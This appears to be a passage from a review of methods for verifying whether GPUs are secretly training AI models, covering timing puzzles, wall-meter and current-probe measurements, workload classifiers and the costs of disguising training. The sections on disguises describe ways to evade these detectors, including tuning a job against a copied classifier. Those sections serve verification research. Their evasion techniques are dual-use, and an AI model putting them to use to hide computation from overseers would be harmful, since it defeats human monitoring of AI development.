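These protections also have limits against someone who can physically open the hardware. Gu and colleagues say that NVIDIA's design is not meant to withstand sophisticated physical attacks, such as opening the chip's package to probe its memory. O'Gara and colleagues say that the physical security of existing protected environments was not designed for untrusted operators or for sites without inspections. These limits matter most when the operator is a government, which could keep the chips for years and experiment on spares.

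### Timing the chip instead of reading its counters

Monfared and colleagues trust neither the host nor the GPU, and rely on the fact that a busy chip answers more slowly. The verifier sends the GPU a puzzle, checks the answer and times the reply. The operator can't replay an old answer because every puzzle contains fresh random data, and can't invent one because the answer has to be correct.

They designed four tests, which load different parts of the chip.

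The proof-of-work test measures how much parallel computation the GPU can spare. The GPU searches for an input whose hash, a scrambled number computed from the input, falls below a target. Guessing is the only known method, so if the GPU tries $R$ inputs per second and each succeeds with probability $p$, the solution time is exponentially distributed with mean $1/(Rp)$. A hidden job that takes a third of the guessing rate raises the mean by half. Individual times vary widely, so Monfared and colleagues recommend averaging at least about 20 solutions. With 20, the standard error of the average is still about 22%, so a small hidden job could go unnoticed. On an NVIDIA T4, an older data-centre GPU, solution times followed the expected distribution. They rose moderately when a small language model using 2 GB of memory ran alongside the test, and more when the model used 9 GB.

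The delay function measures how fast the GPU can do work that it can't split up. It starts with a number $g$ and squares it $T$ times in succession, giving

$$y = g^{2^T} \bmod N,$$

where $N$ is the product of two large secret primes. Each squaring needs the previous result, so extra cores don't shorten a single chain, though the GPU can run many chains side by side. Someone who knew the primes could take a shortcut, so the operator must not learn them. On the T4, with 256 chains, the times were far more predictable than for proof-of-work and grew almost linearly with $T$. Language models running at the same time shifted them, because they competed for the GPU's general-purpose cores.

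The third test measures the tensor cores, the GPU's specialised matrix units. The GPU multiplies two large matrices, $A$ and $B$, that the verifier can regenerate from a short random seed. The verifier checks the product $C$ without repeating the multiplication by picking a random vector $r$ and comparing $A(Br)$ with $Cr$. A wrong product passes each check at most half the time, so it passes all five of the checks Monfared and colleagues used at most 1 time in 32. On an H100, with matrices of 32,768 rows and columns, larger language models running alongside the test caused longer delays.

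The memory-residency test checks whether the GPU's memory is free. The verifier fills part of that memory with random data, which the operator can't compress, and later asks for a hash that requires reading the data in an unpredictable order. If the operator has moved the data to the host's memory to make room for a model, the GPU has to fetch it over the slower PCIe link. Monfared and colleagues made 550 measurements with 60 GB of data on an H100, and replies took over 350 milliseconds longer when the data was in the host's memory. A model with 72 billion parameters didn't fit beside the data, and the reply was visibly late.

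The first three tests run continuously. In a ten-minute comparison with language models running, they added noticeably to power and memory use, and the proof-of-work and delay tests slowed the models. The residency test runs at random moments up to two minutes apart. It used almost no extra power and barely slowed the models, but it is designed to occupy most of the GPU's memory, and an honest operator serving a large model would not have 60 GB free for it.

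The tests run on the operator's own hardware, so the operator could pass the puzzles to another GPU and leave the monitored one free to train. Monfared and colleagues try to limit this with a fingerprint based on rounding differences between GPU models, but it can't distinguish two GPUs of the same model. They consider outsourcing to an identical GPU acceptable, but a verifier who suspects that the operator has undeclared chips probably wouldn't. The timing rule also sets only a minimum speed, so a faster GPU than the declared one could answer in time with capacity left over. If the verifier runs the computing tests only occasionally to save power, the operator can pause the hidden job while answering them.

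Even a perfect result would not show what the GPU is doing. The competing jobs in these experiments appear to have been language models running inference, and they slowed the answers as training presumably would. The tests are better suited to a chip the operator has declared idle than to one that is supposed to be serving customers. Monfared and colleagues do not set thresholds or estimate error rates, and they say that their measurements are not proof of correct execution.

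### Checking the readings against a wall meter

A verifier can also check the GPU's power readings against a meter that the operator doesn't control. Rahman and Tajdari compared the two on a desktop computer with an RTX 5080, by plugging it into a TP-Link smart plug that measured the power of the whole machine once a second. They ran 49 workloads, of which 36 were disguised training, and collected 13,571 pairs of readings. For the other 13, including an idle baseline, the best-fitting line was

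$$\text{wall power} \approx 0.97 \times \text{NVML power} + 76\ \text{W}.$$

If NVML reported 300 W, the wall meter would be expected to show about 367 W, including 76 W used by the rest of the computer. Rahman and Tajdari take the slope of 0.97 as confirmation that NVML tracks changes in GPU power accurately. One would expect a slope slightly above 1, because the computer's power supply wastes some of what it draws. Noise or delay in the NVML readings may have lowered the slope. The typical error was 38 W, so the check works for large discrepancies. If an operator reported an idle GPU while training at 300 W, the meter would read more than 200 W above the expected value.

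The meter also picked up power use that NVML can't measure. Four kinds of disguised training used the main processor heavily, and the machine drew 180–230 W more than NVML reported for the GPU, compared with 68–80 W more for ordinary machine learning and scientific computing. Including the disguised jobs raised the slope to 1.50 and the typical error to 62 W. A verifier could treat such an excess as a reason to look closer, although some honest jobs also use the main processor heavily.

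Rahman and Tajdari compared true readings with the meter but did not test falsified ones. A careful operator would report power accurately, since that is the only reading that can be checked against the meter, and falsify the other eight. The classifier would then have one trustworthy signal, sampled once a second.

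## Reading the workload from a current probe outside the GPU

Rahman and Tajdari's smart plug provided a signal that the operator's software couldn't alter, but it took only one reading a second for a whole computer. Gargiulo and Kulp measured the power cables of a single GPU about ten million times a second. From five seconds of this signal, their classifier identifies whether the GPU is training a model, running inference or doing something unrelated to AI.

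### From the cable to the recording

Their probe, a Rogowski coil, is a loop of coiled wire that wraps around a cable. When the current $I$ in the cable changes, its magnetic field changes too and induces a voltage in the coil,

$$v(t) = M\,\frac{dI}{dt},$$

where $M$ is a constant that depends on the coil's shape. Electronics in the probe add up this voltage over time to recover the changes in the current. A steady current induces no voltage, which is why the probe can't measure average power. The design has advantages in return, according to *iFlexi Current Probe*, the manual for a similar device. The loop opens, so it can go around a live wire without disturbing it. It also has no iron core, which a large current would saturate.

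Gargiulo and Kulp wrapped the coil around all the positive wires of the auxiliary supply to an NVIDIA H200 NVL, the plug-in card version of the H200. The voltage on these wires should be nearly constant, so changes in current follow changes in power.

A training step often lasts about a second, which is far too slow for a probe that responds only above 34 Hz. The step is still visible because its phases make the current fluctuate by different amounts. Gargiulo and Kulp divided each recording into frames of 2 ms and calculated the root mean square of the probe's signal $x$ in each frame,

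$$e = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i^2},$$

where $n$ is about 20,000 samples. The sequence of these values is called the envelope. It is high when the current swings widely and low when the current is steady. So when Gargiulo and Kulp describe the optimizer update as a dip in power, the probe has strictly shown only a dip in the fluctuations. Average power probably falls too, but this probe can't confirm it.

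### What they recorded

The 930 undisguised recordings are each five seconds long and cover seventeen language models with openly available weights, from 4 to 21 billion parameters. Fifteen are dense, meaning they use all their weights for every token, and two are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token.

Each model ran four jobs: inference, full fine-tuning, LoRA and training with gradient accumulation. Gargiulo and Kulp recorded each job ten times and reloaded the model every time, so that nothing left over from an earlier run could influence the result. This gave 170 recordings of inference and 510 of training. The other 250 recordings come from 25 non-AI workloads, including an idle GPU, sorting, Fourier transforms and copying memory. Some are plain matrix multiplications, which load the chip much as a neural network does.

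For each model, the inference recordings used the same batch size as full fine-tuning and LoRA, and all sequences were 512 tokens long, so the classifier can't separate inference from training by how much text each job handled. But the inference recordings contain only repeated forward passes, like prefill, with no decoding. A model serving customers also spends much of its time generating tokens. Because decode is memory-bound like the optimizer update, a server that alternates between prefill and decode might look more like training than any inference recording in this corpus does. Every job also ran in a continuous loop, without the gaps and bursts of real traffic.

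### From the recording to a verdict

The software reduces a recording to 30 features. Of these, 22 describe its spectrum, which shows how much of the fluctuation occurs at each frequency. Fourteen are the shares of the total in bands from 20 Hz to 8 MHz. For a band with power $P_k$, the share is

$$b_k = \frac{P_k}{\sum_j P_j}.$$

Doubling the size of every fluctuation would quadruple each $P_k$ but leave the shares unchanged. The other eight features describe the envelope, including how often and how strongly it repeats and how much of the time it is quiet. None of the 30 features depends on the absolute size of the signal.

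Two random forests make the decision one after the other, as in Rahman and Tajdari's system. Gargiulo and Kulp tested them with the same five-fold cross-validation, but kept all recordings of a model in the same fold, so the forests were always tested on models absent from their training data. They repeated this with four different divisions into folds and two random seeds. Accuracy averaged 97%, and the macro-averaged F1 score was 0.955.

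F1 combines two measures for each class of work. Precision $P$ is the share of recordings labelled as a class that really belong to it, and recall $R$ is the share of the class's recordings that the classifier finds. Then

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R},$$

which is low if either measure is low. The macro average is the plain mean of the three classes' scores, so inference counts as much as training despite having a third as many recordings. A classifier that always answered "training" would be right 54.8% of the time on this corpus, but its macro-averaged F1 would be only 0.24.

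The closest comparison for NVML readings, though inexact, is Rahman and Tajdari's 97.6% average on unfamiliar workloads. The probe therefore doesn't appear to be more accurate on undisguised work, and its main advantage is that the verifier owns it.

The unseen models were also fairly similar to those the classifier was trained on. Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, for example, are built from similar layers, and Gargiulo and Kulp trained both with the same batch size. Workloads with a new kind of network or a very different batch size could be harder to classify.

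Kimpson first checked the result on 300 new recordings made to the same design, where the classifier reached a macro-averaged F1 of 0.933. A second check used Gargiulo and Kulp's published recordings, with 200,000 samples per second and 25 features. The F1 was 0.891 and the accuracy 90.8%, with nearly three times as many errors as in the original. The lower sampling rate can't explain most of this increase, because Gargiulo and Kulp's own F1 was between 0.930 and 0.948 at similar rates. The choice of features may matter more. The signal is real, since the same procedure with shuffled labels scored only 0.306, but 97% looks like the upper end of what to expect. The classifier did even worse on some of Kimpson's other recordings.

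### Why the update stands out

The envelope stays fairly flat during the forward and backward passes, which both consist mainly of matrix multiplication. Gargiulo and Kulp found that the memory-bound update is quieter and has a distinct spectrum. Frequencies above 20 kHz account for 1.47% of the signal during the update, compared with 0.41% in the forward pass, 0.45% in the backward pass and 0.39% in inference. This may be because background noise makes up a larger share of a quieter signal.

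The signal is quiet both during the update and when the GPU is idle, but the frequencies differ. An idle GPU's signal is mostly high-frequency noise and a tone at 500 kHz, while most of the update's signal is below 10 kHz. Gargiulo and Kulp later added a separate test for the dip, based on this difference, to catch disguised training.

### Why a slower recording is nearly as good

Almost all of the signal lies below 20 kHz. Kimpson found the same in bursts recorded at 100 million samples a second, where 99.3% of a training signal's variance was below that frequency.

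A rough calculation suggests why. For Llama-3.1-8B on an H200, the timings from Kukreja and colleagues leave about 84 ms of each step for the forward and backward passes. If a third of this is the forward pass, each of the model's 32 layers takes about 0.9 ms, so the per-layer pattern repeats roughly 1,100 times a second. Gargiulo and Kulp processed eight sequences at a time instead of one, which could slow the pattern to about 150 repeats a second. This fits their observation that the phases of training differ most clearly below 200 Hz. The individual operations within a layer are faster, but probably mostly in the kilohertz range. The card's capacitors and voltage regulators smooth out some of the quickest changes before they reach the cable.

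Gargiulo and Kulp cut the sampling rate 256-fold, from 9.77 million samples a second to about 38,000, which is still enough to capture frequencies up to 19 kHz. Accuracy fell only slightly, from 96.6% to 94.6%, and F1 fell from 0.955 to 0.928, even though the lower rate removed six of the 30 features. The lowest accuracy, 92.1%, came at twice that rate, so some of the differences between rates are probably due to chance.

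A verifier who monitors continuously and stores two bytes per sample would collect about 1.7 TB per GPU per day at the full rate and about 6.6 GB at the reduced rate.

A slower digitiser needs a filter in front of it to prevent false ripples like those in slow NVML readings. Kimpson recorded 199,808 samples a second without a filter. The variance from false ripples was at most 0.32% of the genuine variance during training, but it could have been up to 13 times the genuine variance on an idle GPU, whose signal is weak. Readings from an idle GPU could therefore vary with the equipment, even if readings from a busy one do not.

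The cut also doesn't mean that an ordinary power meter would work. A facility meter that takes ten readings a second can't capture anything faster than 5 Hz, and the probe doesn't respond below 34 Hz, so they record separate parts of the signal.

### When a training step outlasts the recording

Gargiulo and Kulp designed the corpus so that every training recording contains at least one complete optimizer update. For gradient accumulation, which delays the update, they chose the number of micro-batches to fit a full cycle into five seconds. The cycles whose length they report lasted 1.06 to 1.24 seconds, so each of those recordings contains about four updates. Kimpson defined a training window the same way and excluded windows containing only part of a step from the detection rates.

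This is reasonable for testing whether the update is recognisable. But it means that the reported rates apply only when an update is present, and a verifier can't choose when to look. If a step lasts $T$ seconds, an update lasts $u$ and a window lasts $W$, then for steps longer than the window the share of windows with a complete update is

$$\frac{W-u}{T}.$$

Published step times vary widely. Kimpson and colleagues assume in their simulations that each step of a large run takes 0.7 to 2 seconds. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (Chaudhary, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) cites production measurements in which the power of H100 clusters swings at intervals from one second to tens of seconds. The table gives measured step times from *SCAPE* (2026), a study of communication between chips during training, and *MegaScale* (2024), which describes a training system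 built at ByteDance.

| Model being trained | GPUs | Step time | Five-second windows with a complete update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 million parameters (*SCAPE*) | 64 | 1.75 s | all |
| 175 billion parameters (*MegaScale*) | 12,288 | 6.34 s | at most 79% |
| 175 billion parameters (*MegaScale*) | 3,072 | 23.66 s | at most 21% |
| 175 billion parameters, smaller batch (*MegaScale*) | 256 | 32.0 s | at most 16% |

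The percentages come from the formula, ignoring the length of the update. The *MegaScale* runs date from 2023 or early 2024, and newer chips would finish the same step sooner, though operators tend to use faster chips to train on more data. A long step also doesn't imply that an operator is hiding anything. Chaudhary and colleagues suggest that operators change the step time, by adjusting gradient accumulation or batch size, to avoid driving oscillations in the power grid.

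A verifier who watches for longer will still see updates, about 150 an hour at 23.66 seconds a step. But most windows would contain only forward and backward passes, which the classifier might call inference, so the verifier would have to act on the occasional window that looks like training. An hour contains 720 five-second windows, so a 1% false-positive rate would produce about seven false flags an hour on a GPU running only inference. Flags that recur at a regular interval would be much stronger evidence than isolated ones, but this can't be tested on separate five-second recordings.

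A longer window would catch more updates, but each would take up a smaller share of it. *MegaScale* spread its 175-billion-parameter model over groups of 64 GPUs, so each GPU held about 2.7 billion parameters. At the memory speed that Kukreja and colleagues measured for AdamW on an H200, updating them would take about 17 ms, or 0.3% of a 6.34-second step. In the disguised runs that Gargiulo and Kulp found hardest to detect, the update took up about 1% of the recording, and the forests often missed it because their features summarise the whole recording. By this measure, a large undisguised run could be harder to recognise than a small disguised one.

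However, GPUs in a large run also slow down while they exchange gradients, which may produce a dip of its own. Gargiulo and Kulp trained on one GPU, so their recordings contain no such exchanges, and the classifier's response to them is unknown.

### One card and a cable to clamp

All of these measurements come from one GPU model, the H200 NVL, at one host, Amodo Design, which provides instrumented GPUs for AI security research. Kimpson may even have used the same card as Gargiulo and Kulp. Kimpson's recordings show that the measurement can be repeated, but not that it works on other hardware. Gargiulo and Kulp are encouraged by the NVML classifier's success on GPU models it wasn't trained on. That success is limited evidence that the probe would work on other cards, because the current in a cable also depends on the card's power circuitry, which varies between designs.

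The probe's coil is on the auxiliary cables, so it also misses the current that a plug-in card draws through the PCIe slot connecting it to the computer. The PCIe standard allows up to 75 W through the slot, and the H200 NVL can draw up to 600 W, so the cables carry most of the power at full load.

The more serious obstacle is that many GPUs in large training clusters have no such cables. In NVIDIA's eight-GPU training servers, each GPU is a module that draws power through connectors on a shared circuit board. A verifier would have to build a sensor into the board or measure the supply to several GPUs at once, and Kimpson did not test one probe on several GPUs.

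Even where the cables exist, Gargiulo and Kulp think the probes would probably require continuous on-site monitoring. A verifier might reduce the work by fitting probes to a random sample of GPUs. If a hidden run occupied a tenth of a cluster, 30 randomly placed probes would all miss it about 4% of the time. But sampling fails if the operator can keep the run off the probed GPUs, and an operator who can see the probes could do that. Kimpson and colleagues think verifiers will rarely get this close to the hardware.

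## How training can be disguised and what the disguise costs

Even when the counters are secured or a probe is clamped to the cable, an operator can still change the computation itself, slowing training down, breaking it up or mixing it with other work until its signal resembles that of a permitted job. Rahman and Tajdari wrote disguised training programs and then measured how often their own detectors caught them, as did Gargiulo and Kulp.

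The disguises fall into a few classes according to what the operator changes. Researchers have measured only some of the costs in the table, and the rest follow from how each disguise works.

| What the operator changes | Why it misleads a detector | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| The load on the chip | Training no longer shows its usual high, steady activity | Time, because the chip does less each hour |
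| The use of memory | Memory use no longer rises or stays high as training's does | Smaller batches, or very little if the operator only claims memory early |
| The share of unrelated work | The signal partly matches scientific computing or mining | The computing spent on that work |
| The share of inference (dilution) | Training fills only a small part of each window | The computing spent on inference, unless someone wants the output |
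| The optimizer update | The phase that inference lacks becomes smaller, rarer or more scattered | Slower training, or limits on what the model can learn |
| The division of work between GPUs | No single GPU shows the whole pattern | Extra communication and waiting |

Operators can combine these disguises. Diluted LoRA, for example, mixes a lot of inference with fine-tuning that makes a very small update, and it was the hardest disguise for both detectors to catch.

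### Five rounds against the NVML classifier

In each of five rounds, Rahman and Tajdari wrote disguises aimed at the current classifier's weaknesses, then retrained the classifier on recordings of those disguises, a step they call hardening. They ended up with 20 families of evasion strategy, some with several variants. One family has eleven variants that pad training with idle time, leaving the GPU idle for up to 95% of the run.

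The table gives the range of detection rates in each round. The last column comes from leave-one-strategy-out tests, in which the classifier trains on other disguises but not on the family it has to detect.

| Round | New disguises | Before hardening | After training on the same strategies | With the tested family left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Uneven, low or interrupted load | 6–96% | 100% | 59–100% |
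| 2 | Less memory, slower clocks, imitation of other work | 20–95% | 100% | 80–100% |
| 3 | Training mixed into inference | 48–57% | 100% | 87–100% |
| 4, one GPU | Combinations, gradient accumulation, idle padding | 83–100% | 100% | 98–100% |
| 4, several GPUs | Online learning and dilution spread over GPUs | 71–100% | 100% | 99.6–100% |
| 5 | White-box strategies | 6–100% | 100% | 43–87% |

New disguises often evaded detection. A classifier trained only on ordinary jobs detected none of the training in one Round 2 family of disguises, which used a control loop to regulate the GPU's load.

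The 100% rates after retraining are weak evidence of how well a classifier would do against an operator who keeps its method secret. Retraining requires labelled recordings of the disguise, which Rahman and Tajdari had because they wrote the disguise themselves. A verifier would have to think of the same disguise independently or learn about it some other way, such as from a whistleblower.

The rates with the family left out are therefore the most relevant to a verifier. They average 95.2% over the 18 ordinary families and 92.2% with the two white-box families included. (Gargiulo and Kulp cite this average as 98.2%, but that figure is the classifier's accuracy on the whole set of recordings.) Each family counts equally in the average, whereas a real evader would look for the weakest point. Five families fell below 90%:

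- low load, at 59.1%
- load regulated by a control loop, at 80.4%
- dilution with inference, at 87.3%
- white-box full fine-tuning, at 87.4%
- white-box diluted LoRA, at 42.6%

Training at low load is one of the simplest disguises, yet surprisingly only white-box LoRA evaded detection better. The way the classifier was tested may explain this. Rahman and Tajdari's methods section describes training the classifier on every other strategy, but the notes to their results mention only strategies from the same and earlier rounds. If the notes are right, the classifier that missed 41% of the low-load training had learned from only two other families of disguise, and the final version might catch more of it.

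The classifier did best on training spread over several GPUs. Rahman and Tajdari attribute this to traffic between the GPUs, and say the classifier learned to recognise particular exchanges over NVLink. But the only traffic included in the nine readings is over PCIe, so the classifier could at most have picked up those exchanges indirectly, through their effect on power or utilisation.

Two of the four multi-GPU families are versions of online learning, in which a model trains on data as it arrives, and the other two are versions of dilution. Leaving one family out of the training data still leaves a similar one in, so the 99.6% result shows only that the classifier can handle a variation on a known disguise. The advantage is probably real, since the classifier caught at least 71% before it had trained on any of these families. But the multi-GPU disguises date from Round 4, before the evader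 had access to the classifier's internals, and nobody has reported a white-box attack on a multi-GPU run.

Rahman and Tajdari don't give a false-positive rate for each round, so it is unclear whether the improvement led to more false alarms for honest operators. In Round 5 they added more recordings of ordinary language-model inference on data-centre GPUs to the classifier's training data. This may mean that the hardened classifier had started to misclassify such inference as training, though they don't say so.

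### When the evader knows the detector

In Round 5, Rahman and Tajdari let the evader examine the classifier from Round 4. One disguise used the length of the classifier's windows to time the training so that no window contained much of it. Another ran a copy of the classifier during the job and switched from training to other work whenever the copy's output suggested training. The best disguise escaped detection 94% of the time.

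Rahman and Tajdari call this "a disaster scenario for governance" and compare it to a developer infiltrating the regulator and stealing the classifier. But they argue that the damage is limited, because a classifier trained on a few white-box attacks resists others much better.

The opposing view is that the analysis should start by assuming the evader has white-box access to the detector, at least between states. If two rival governments agreed to limit training, neither would want to be judged by a detector that the other had built and might have rigged, so both would insist on inspecting it. The evader would then get the detector through the agreement and would not need to steal it.

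Cryptographers make a similar assumption in Kerckhoffs's principle, that a system should stay secure even if everything about it except the key is public. Rahman and Tajdari have already released their classifier and invited others to defeat it, and Gargiulo and Kulp have published their recordings, from which anyone could train a close copy of their classifier.

Which view is right depends on who is monitoring whom. A national regulator that monitors companies could keep its current classifier secret and retrain it often, so a white-box attack would require a leak. Under a treaty, it might not be possible to keep the classifier secret.

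An evader with a copy of the classifier in use is in the same position as the evader at the start of Round 5, when detection fell as low as 6%. The 42.6% figure does not apply to this case, because it describes a classifier that had been retrained on other white-box attacks after the evader had tuned its strategy to an older version.

The gap between detection rates of 6% and 42.6% matters a lot because a verifier can watch a job for more than one window. Suppose these rates are shares of windows and the classifier flags about 3% of honest windows, as it did across all the recordings. Over 20 windows, a job with a 42.6% rate would raise eight or nine flags on average, while an honest job would raise fewer than one. A job with a 6% rate would raise about one, which is hard to tell from honest work. This calculation is optimistic, since the classifier may flag a few honest workloads all the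 time instead of spreading its errors evenly.

Rahman and Tajdari did not run a sixth round in which the evader had the final classifier. They say more white-box rounds are needed to find out whether resistance keeps improving or an evader with access to the classifier can always avoid detection.

Even if a detector's design is public, the verifier could keep the measurement schedule secret by choosing at random when to measure and which chips to check, and drawing a new schedule for every inspection. This would weaken disguises that depend on knowing when each measurement window begins. It would do much less against steady dilution, where one window looks much like the next.

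### Four disguises against the current probe

Gargiulo and Kulp tested four disguises on all seventeen of their language models, recording each combination of model and disguise ten times. The disguises were splitting the optimizer update into small chunks with inference in between, slowing the training down (throttling), diluting it with decoy inference, and diluting LoRA training in the same way.

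Unlike Rahman and Tajdari, they measured what the disguises cost. The penalty is the share of training throughput lost,

$$\text{penalty} = 1 - \frac{\text{training tokens per second, disguised}}{\text{training tokens per second, ordinary full fine-tuning}},$$

and decoy tokens don't count. They reported it for four models, of 4 to 21 billion parameters. In the table below, the penalties run from the cheapest of these models to the most expensive, while the detection rates are 95% intervals for the average over all seventeen models.

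| Disguise | Detection before hardening | Detection by a hardened classifier, with this disguise left out | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chunked optimizer | 100% | 100% | 28–56% |
| Throttling | 74–92% | 100% | 39–42% |
| Dilution | 80–100% | 99–100% | 48–56% |
| Diluted LoRA | 30–74% | 48–88% | 34–69% |
| Diluted LoRA, with a test for the power dip | 90–100% | 98–100% | 34–69% |

The update is the phase that makes training most recognisable, but splitting it did nothing to hide the training. One possible reason is that the classifier's features summarise the whole five-second recording, so many short quiet spells may affect them as much as one long one.

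Diluted LoRA worked as a disguise because its update was too brief to shift those features much. A classifier trained on examples of diluted LoRA from some models caught it 86–100% of the time on others, so an unfamiliar disguise was harder to detect than a familiar disguise on an unfamiliar model.

Gargiulo and Kulp's extra test looks for the update directly. They recalculated the envelope $e$ (the size of the current's fluctuations) in frames of 0.5 ms and smoothed it over 20 ms to get $\bar e_{20}$. The depth of the deepest dip is

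$$d = 1 - \frac{\min_t \bar e_{20}(t)}{\operatorname{median}(e)}.$$

A recording with a flat envelope gives a $d$ near 0, and one with a moment of near silence gives a $d$ near 1. Because the formula uses the minimum, a single brief update has the same effect on $d$ however much inference surrounds it. Diluted LoRA typically gave a $d$ of about 0.68. The test relabels a recording from inference to training if $d$ exceeds a threshold (0.32 for the hardened classifier) and more than half of the signal's power during the dip is below 10 kHz. The second condition excludes dips that occur when the GPU goes idle.

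The random forests were trained without examples of diluted LoRA, but it was not really an unseen disguise for this test, because Gargiulo and Kulp designed the test after seeing how diluted LoRA evaded detection by the forests. A different disguise might not leave a deep dip. Gargiulo and Kulp did not try the test against an operator who knew about it.

They also set the threshold just high enough that the test relabelled none of their genuine inference or non-AI recordings, so it could not add false alarms there. When they set the threshold on some recordings and checked it on others, the test raised the hardened classifier's false-alarm rate by about 2.5 percentage points. With consecutive five-second windows, that would be about 18 extra false flags an hour on each GPU that isn't training a model.

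Gargiulo and Kulp conclude that the probe's speed makes these disguises substantially harder. The dip test supports this, because NVML readings taken once a second would miss most dips lasting tens of milliseconds. The detection rates are weaker evidence because the two studies tested different opponents. Rahman and Tajdari's 42.6% comes from an evader who had examined an earlier version of the classifier, while Gargiulo and Kulp did not tune their diluted LoRA against their own classifier.

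The dilution was probably lighter as well. A training step takes about as much compute as three forward passes, so running $N$ inference batches per training batch of the same size reduces training throughput by $N/(N+3)$. The 48–56% reduction that Gargiulo and Kulp measured corresponds to an $N$ of three or four. Rahman and Tajdari went up to 20, which would reduce throughput by 87%.

Kimpson later tested the published forests on a different disguise, in which training runs as a second program alongside declared inference and uses the capacity that inference leaves spare. The three test runs had target training shares of 25%, 50% and 75%. The hardened forest detected all three, but it also flagged every window of genuine prefill as training. The unhardened forest flagged only 2.4% of the prefill, but missed the 50% run completely.

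Prefill is a large part of serving a language model, so the hardened forest would be unusable on such a server. Gargiulo and Kulp's inference recordings resemble prefill, which makes the failure more worrying. However, Kimpson's model had 168 million parameters, while theirs had at least 4 billion, and his equipment took far fewer samples a second. Some of the errors may come from these differences rather than the hardening.

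### Whether energy gives training away

Rahman and Tajdari also think the extra energy of the backward pass gives defenders a lasting advantage. They expect energy to matter more over time as evaders learn to defeat other features.

But training takes three times the energy of inference only per token, and a power reading doesn't include a token count. Suppose that a forward pass uses energy $\varepsilon$ per token, and that the GPU serves $N_s$ tokens and trains on $N_t$. Ignoring the optimizer update, it uses

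$$E = \varepsilon\,(N_s + 3N_t).$$

One token of training adds as much to $E$ as three tokens of inference, so an operator who trains on a million tokens can explain the energy by claiming to have served three million.

A verifier who could count the tokens independently would be in a better position. With a total of $N = N_s + N_t$, the amount of training is

$$N_t = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{E}{\varepsilon} - N\right).$$

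But this only works if the verifier knows $\varepsilon$ accurately. With 20 tokens of inference for every token of training, the energy per token is just 10% higher than for pure inference. In Wang and colleagues' recordings, the number of simultaneous requests changed the energy per token far more than that, so a 10% excess would be easy to explain as a slight drop in simultaneous requests.

Rahman and Tajdari say their evidence is consistent with the energy argument, and add that inference uses less power than training in Microsoft's Azure data centres. But the Azure comparison describes ordinary operation, in which nobody was trying to make the two look alike. In Round 3, Rahman and Tajdari gave the classifier cumulative energy and the correlation between power and memory use as features. They don't report how it performs without these features. Even with them, it caught only 87.3% of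 ordinary dilution when that family of disguises was left out of its training data.

The argument doesn't apply to Gargiulo and Kulp's probe, which can't measure energy.

Energy use limits hidden training, since a GPU that used energy $E$ can't have trained on more than $E/3\varepsilon$ tokens. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) shows that very different amounts of computation can produce the same power trace, so this limit is fairly loose.

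### Who would pay

Even if a disguise works, losing 28–69% of throughput would stretch a 100-day run to 139–326 days on the same chips. To finish on time, the operator would need 1.4 to 3.3 times as many chips.

Rahman and Tajdari say that the economics of dilution and idle padding are "unviable at frontier scale", but they did not measure the penalty. They are clearly right about the extreme cases, since a GPU that is idle 95% of the time takes twenty times as long to do the same work. The penalties that Gargiulo and Kulp measured are much smaller, and they were not higher for larger models. The penalty for splitting the update was about 55% on the two smaller models, 34% on a 14-billion-parameter model and 28% on a 21-billion-parameter model. Four models are too few to establish a trend, and the largest is a mixture-of-experts model, which may behave differently.

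The measured penalties also include decoy inference as wasted computing. A company with millions of users already runs a huge amount of inference for them and could mix its training into that. Kimpson's disguise worked this way, though he did not report how much it slowed either job. Such a company would mainly give up speed on each chip. With 20 batches of inference for every batch of training, about 13% of the computing goes to training, so 100,000 GPUs serving customers could hide the equivalent of about 13,000 that only train. The GPUs would still have to exchange gradients, and the NVML classifier did best on runs that used several GPUs.

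Other drawbacks don't appear in the throughput figures. LoRA normally runs much faster than full fine-tuning, so an operator who would have used LoRA anyway loses more than the 34–69% in the table. LoRA also adapts an existing model, so the hardest disguise to catch is poorly suited to the large runs from scratch that compute thresholds are meant to cover. That disguise would matter more under an agreement that also restricted fine-tuning. When Kimpson and colleagues simulated disguises against a facility's power meter, the one that hid best did not reduce throughput but needed 93% more computing to reach the same loss.

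Whether these drawbacks deter an operator depends on its motive. Gangwal and colleagues expected that cryptocurrency miners could hide by mining more slowly, but would earn less. Lost profit strongly deters a miner, who has no other reason to mine. Slower training would probably also deter a company competing closely with others, because a run that takes three times as long may not be worth starting.

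A government that wanted a prohibited model for military use might be willing to pay more and wait longer, in which case the disguise would only delay it. A longer run also gives the verifier more windows in which to catch it, but they help only if the disguised run is still flagged more often than honest work.

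## Checking a GPU against recordings of its declared work

Every detector described so far looks for training, so it works only as well as its designers anticipated the ways training could be disguised. A verifier could instead have the operator declare what a GPU will run, record the GPU doing that work, and flag any later activity that doesn't match the recordings. This method, the signature check, needs no examples of forbidden work. It also leaves an evader fewer options, because hidden training has to resemble one of the declared jobs rather than just look unlike training.

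### Recording the permitted work

Scher and Thiergart (2024) distinguish the two approaches in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. They consider two governments, such as those of the United States and China, that want to check each other's compliance with an agreement. By default, one government trains a classifier on its own chips and applies it to the other's. The other government may use different models, software or even chips, and it can reshape its work to fool the classifier. In their example, training uses 40% of a chip's capacity and inference uses 20%, so an operator who slowed training to match inference would need twice the time or twice the chips, which a government might accept.

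Scher and Thiergart's alternative starts by giving an inspector temporary access to the operator's code. The inspector confirms that the chips are running a particular permitted job, such as serving one model on a cluster of a given size, and records their power draw or network traffic while they run it. Afterwards the inspector monitors only the power draw or traffic, and reviews the code again if the readings drift from the recordings or if the operator introduces a new type of job. Scher and Thiergart think this could be practical because a large share of AI chips will probably run a small number of inference workloads.

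Access to code is still a lot to ask of a rival. Inspectors might have to live on site with limited contact with home, perhaps until the secrets they had seen were out of date. They would also need to be sure that the code they read was the code that was running. A model should load a chip in much the same way whether it is answering questions about sports or cybersecurity, so the operator could use harmless prompts for the recording and inspectors wouldn't need to see sensitive data. For the same reason, the check can't show what a model is being used for.

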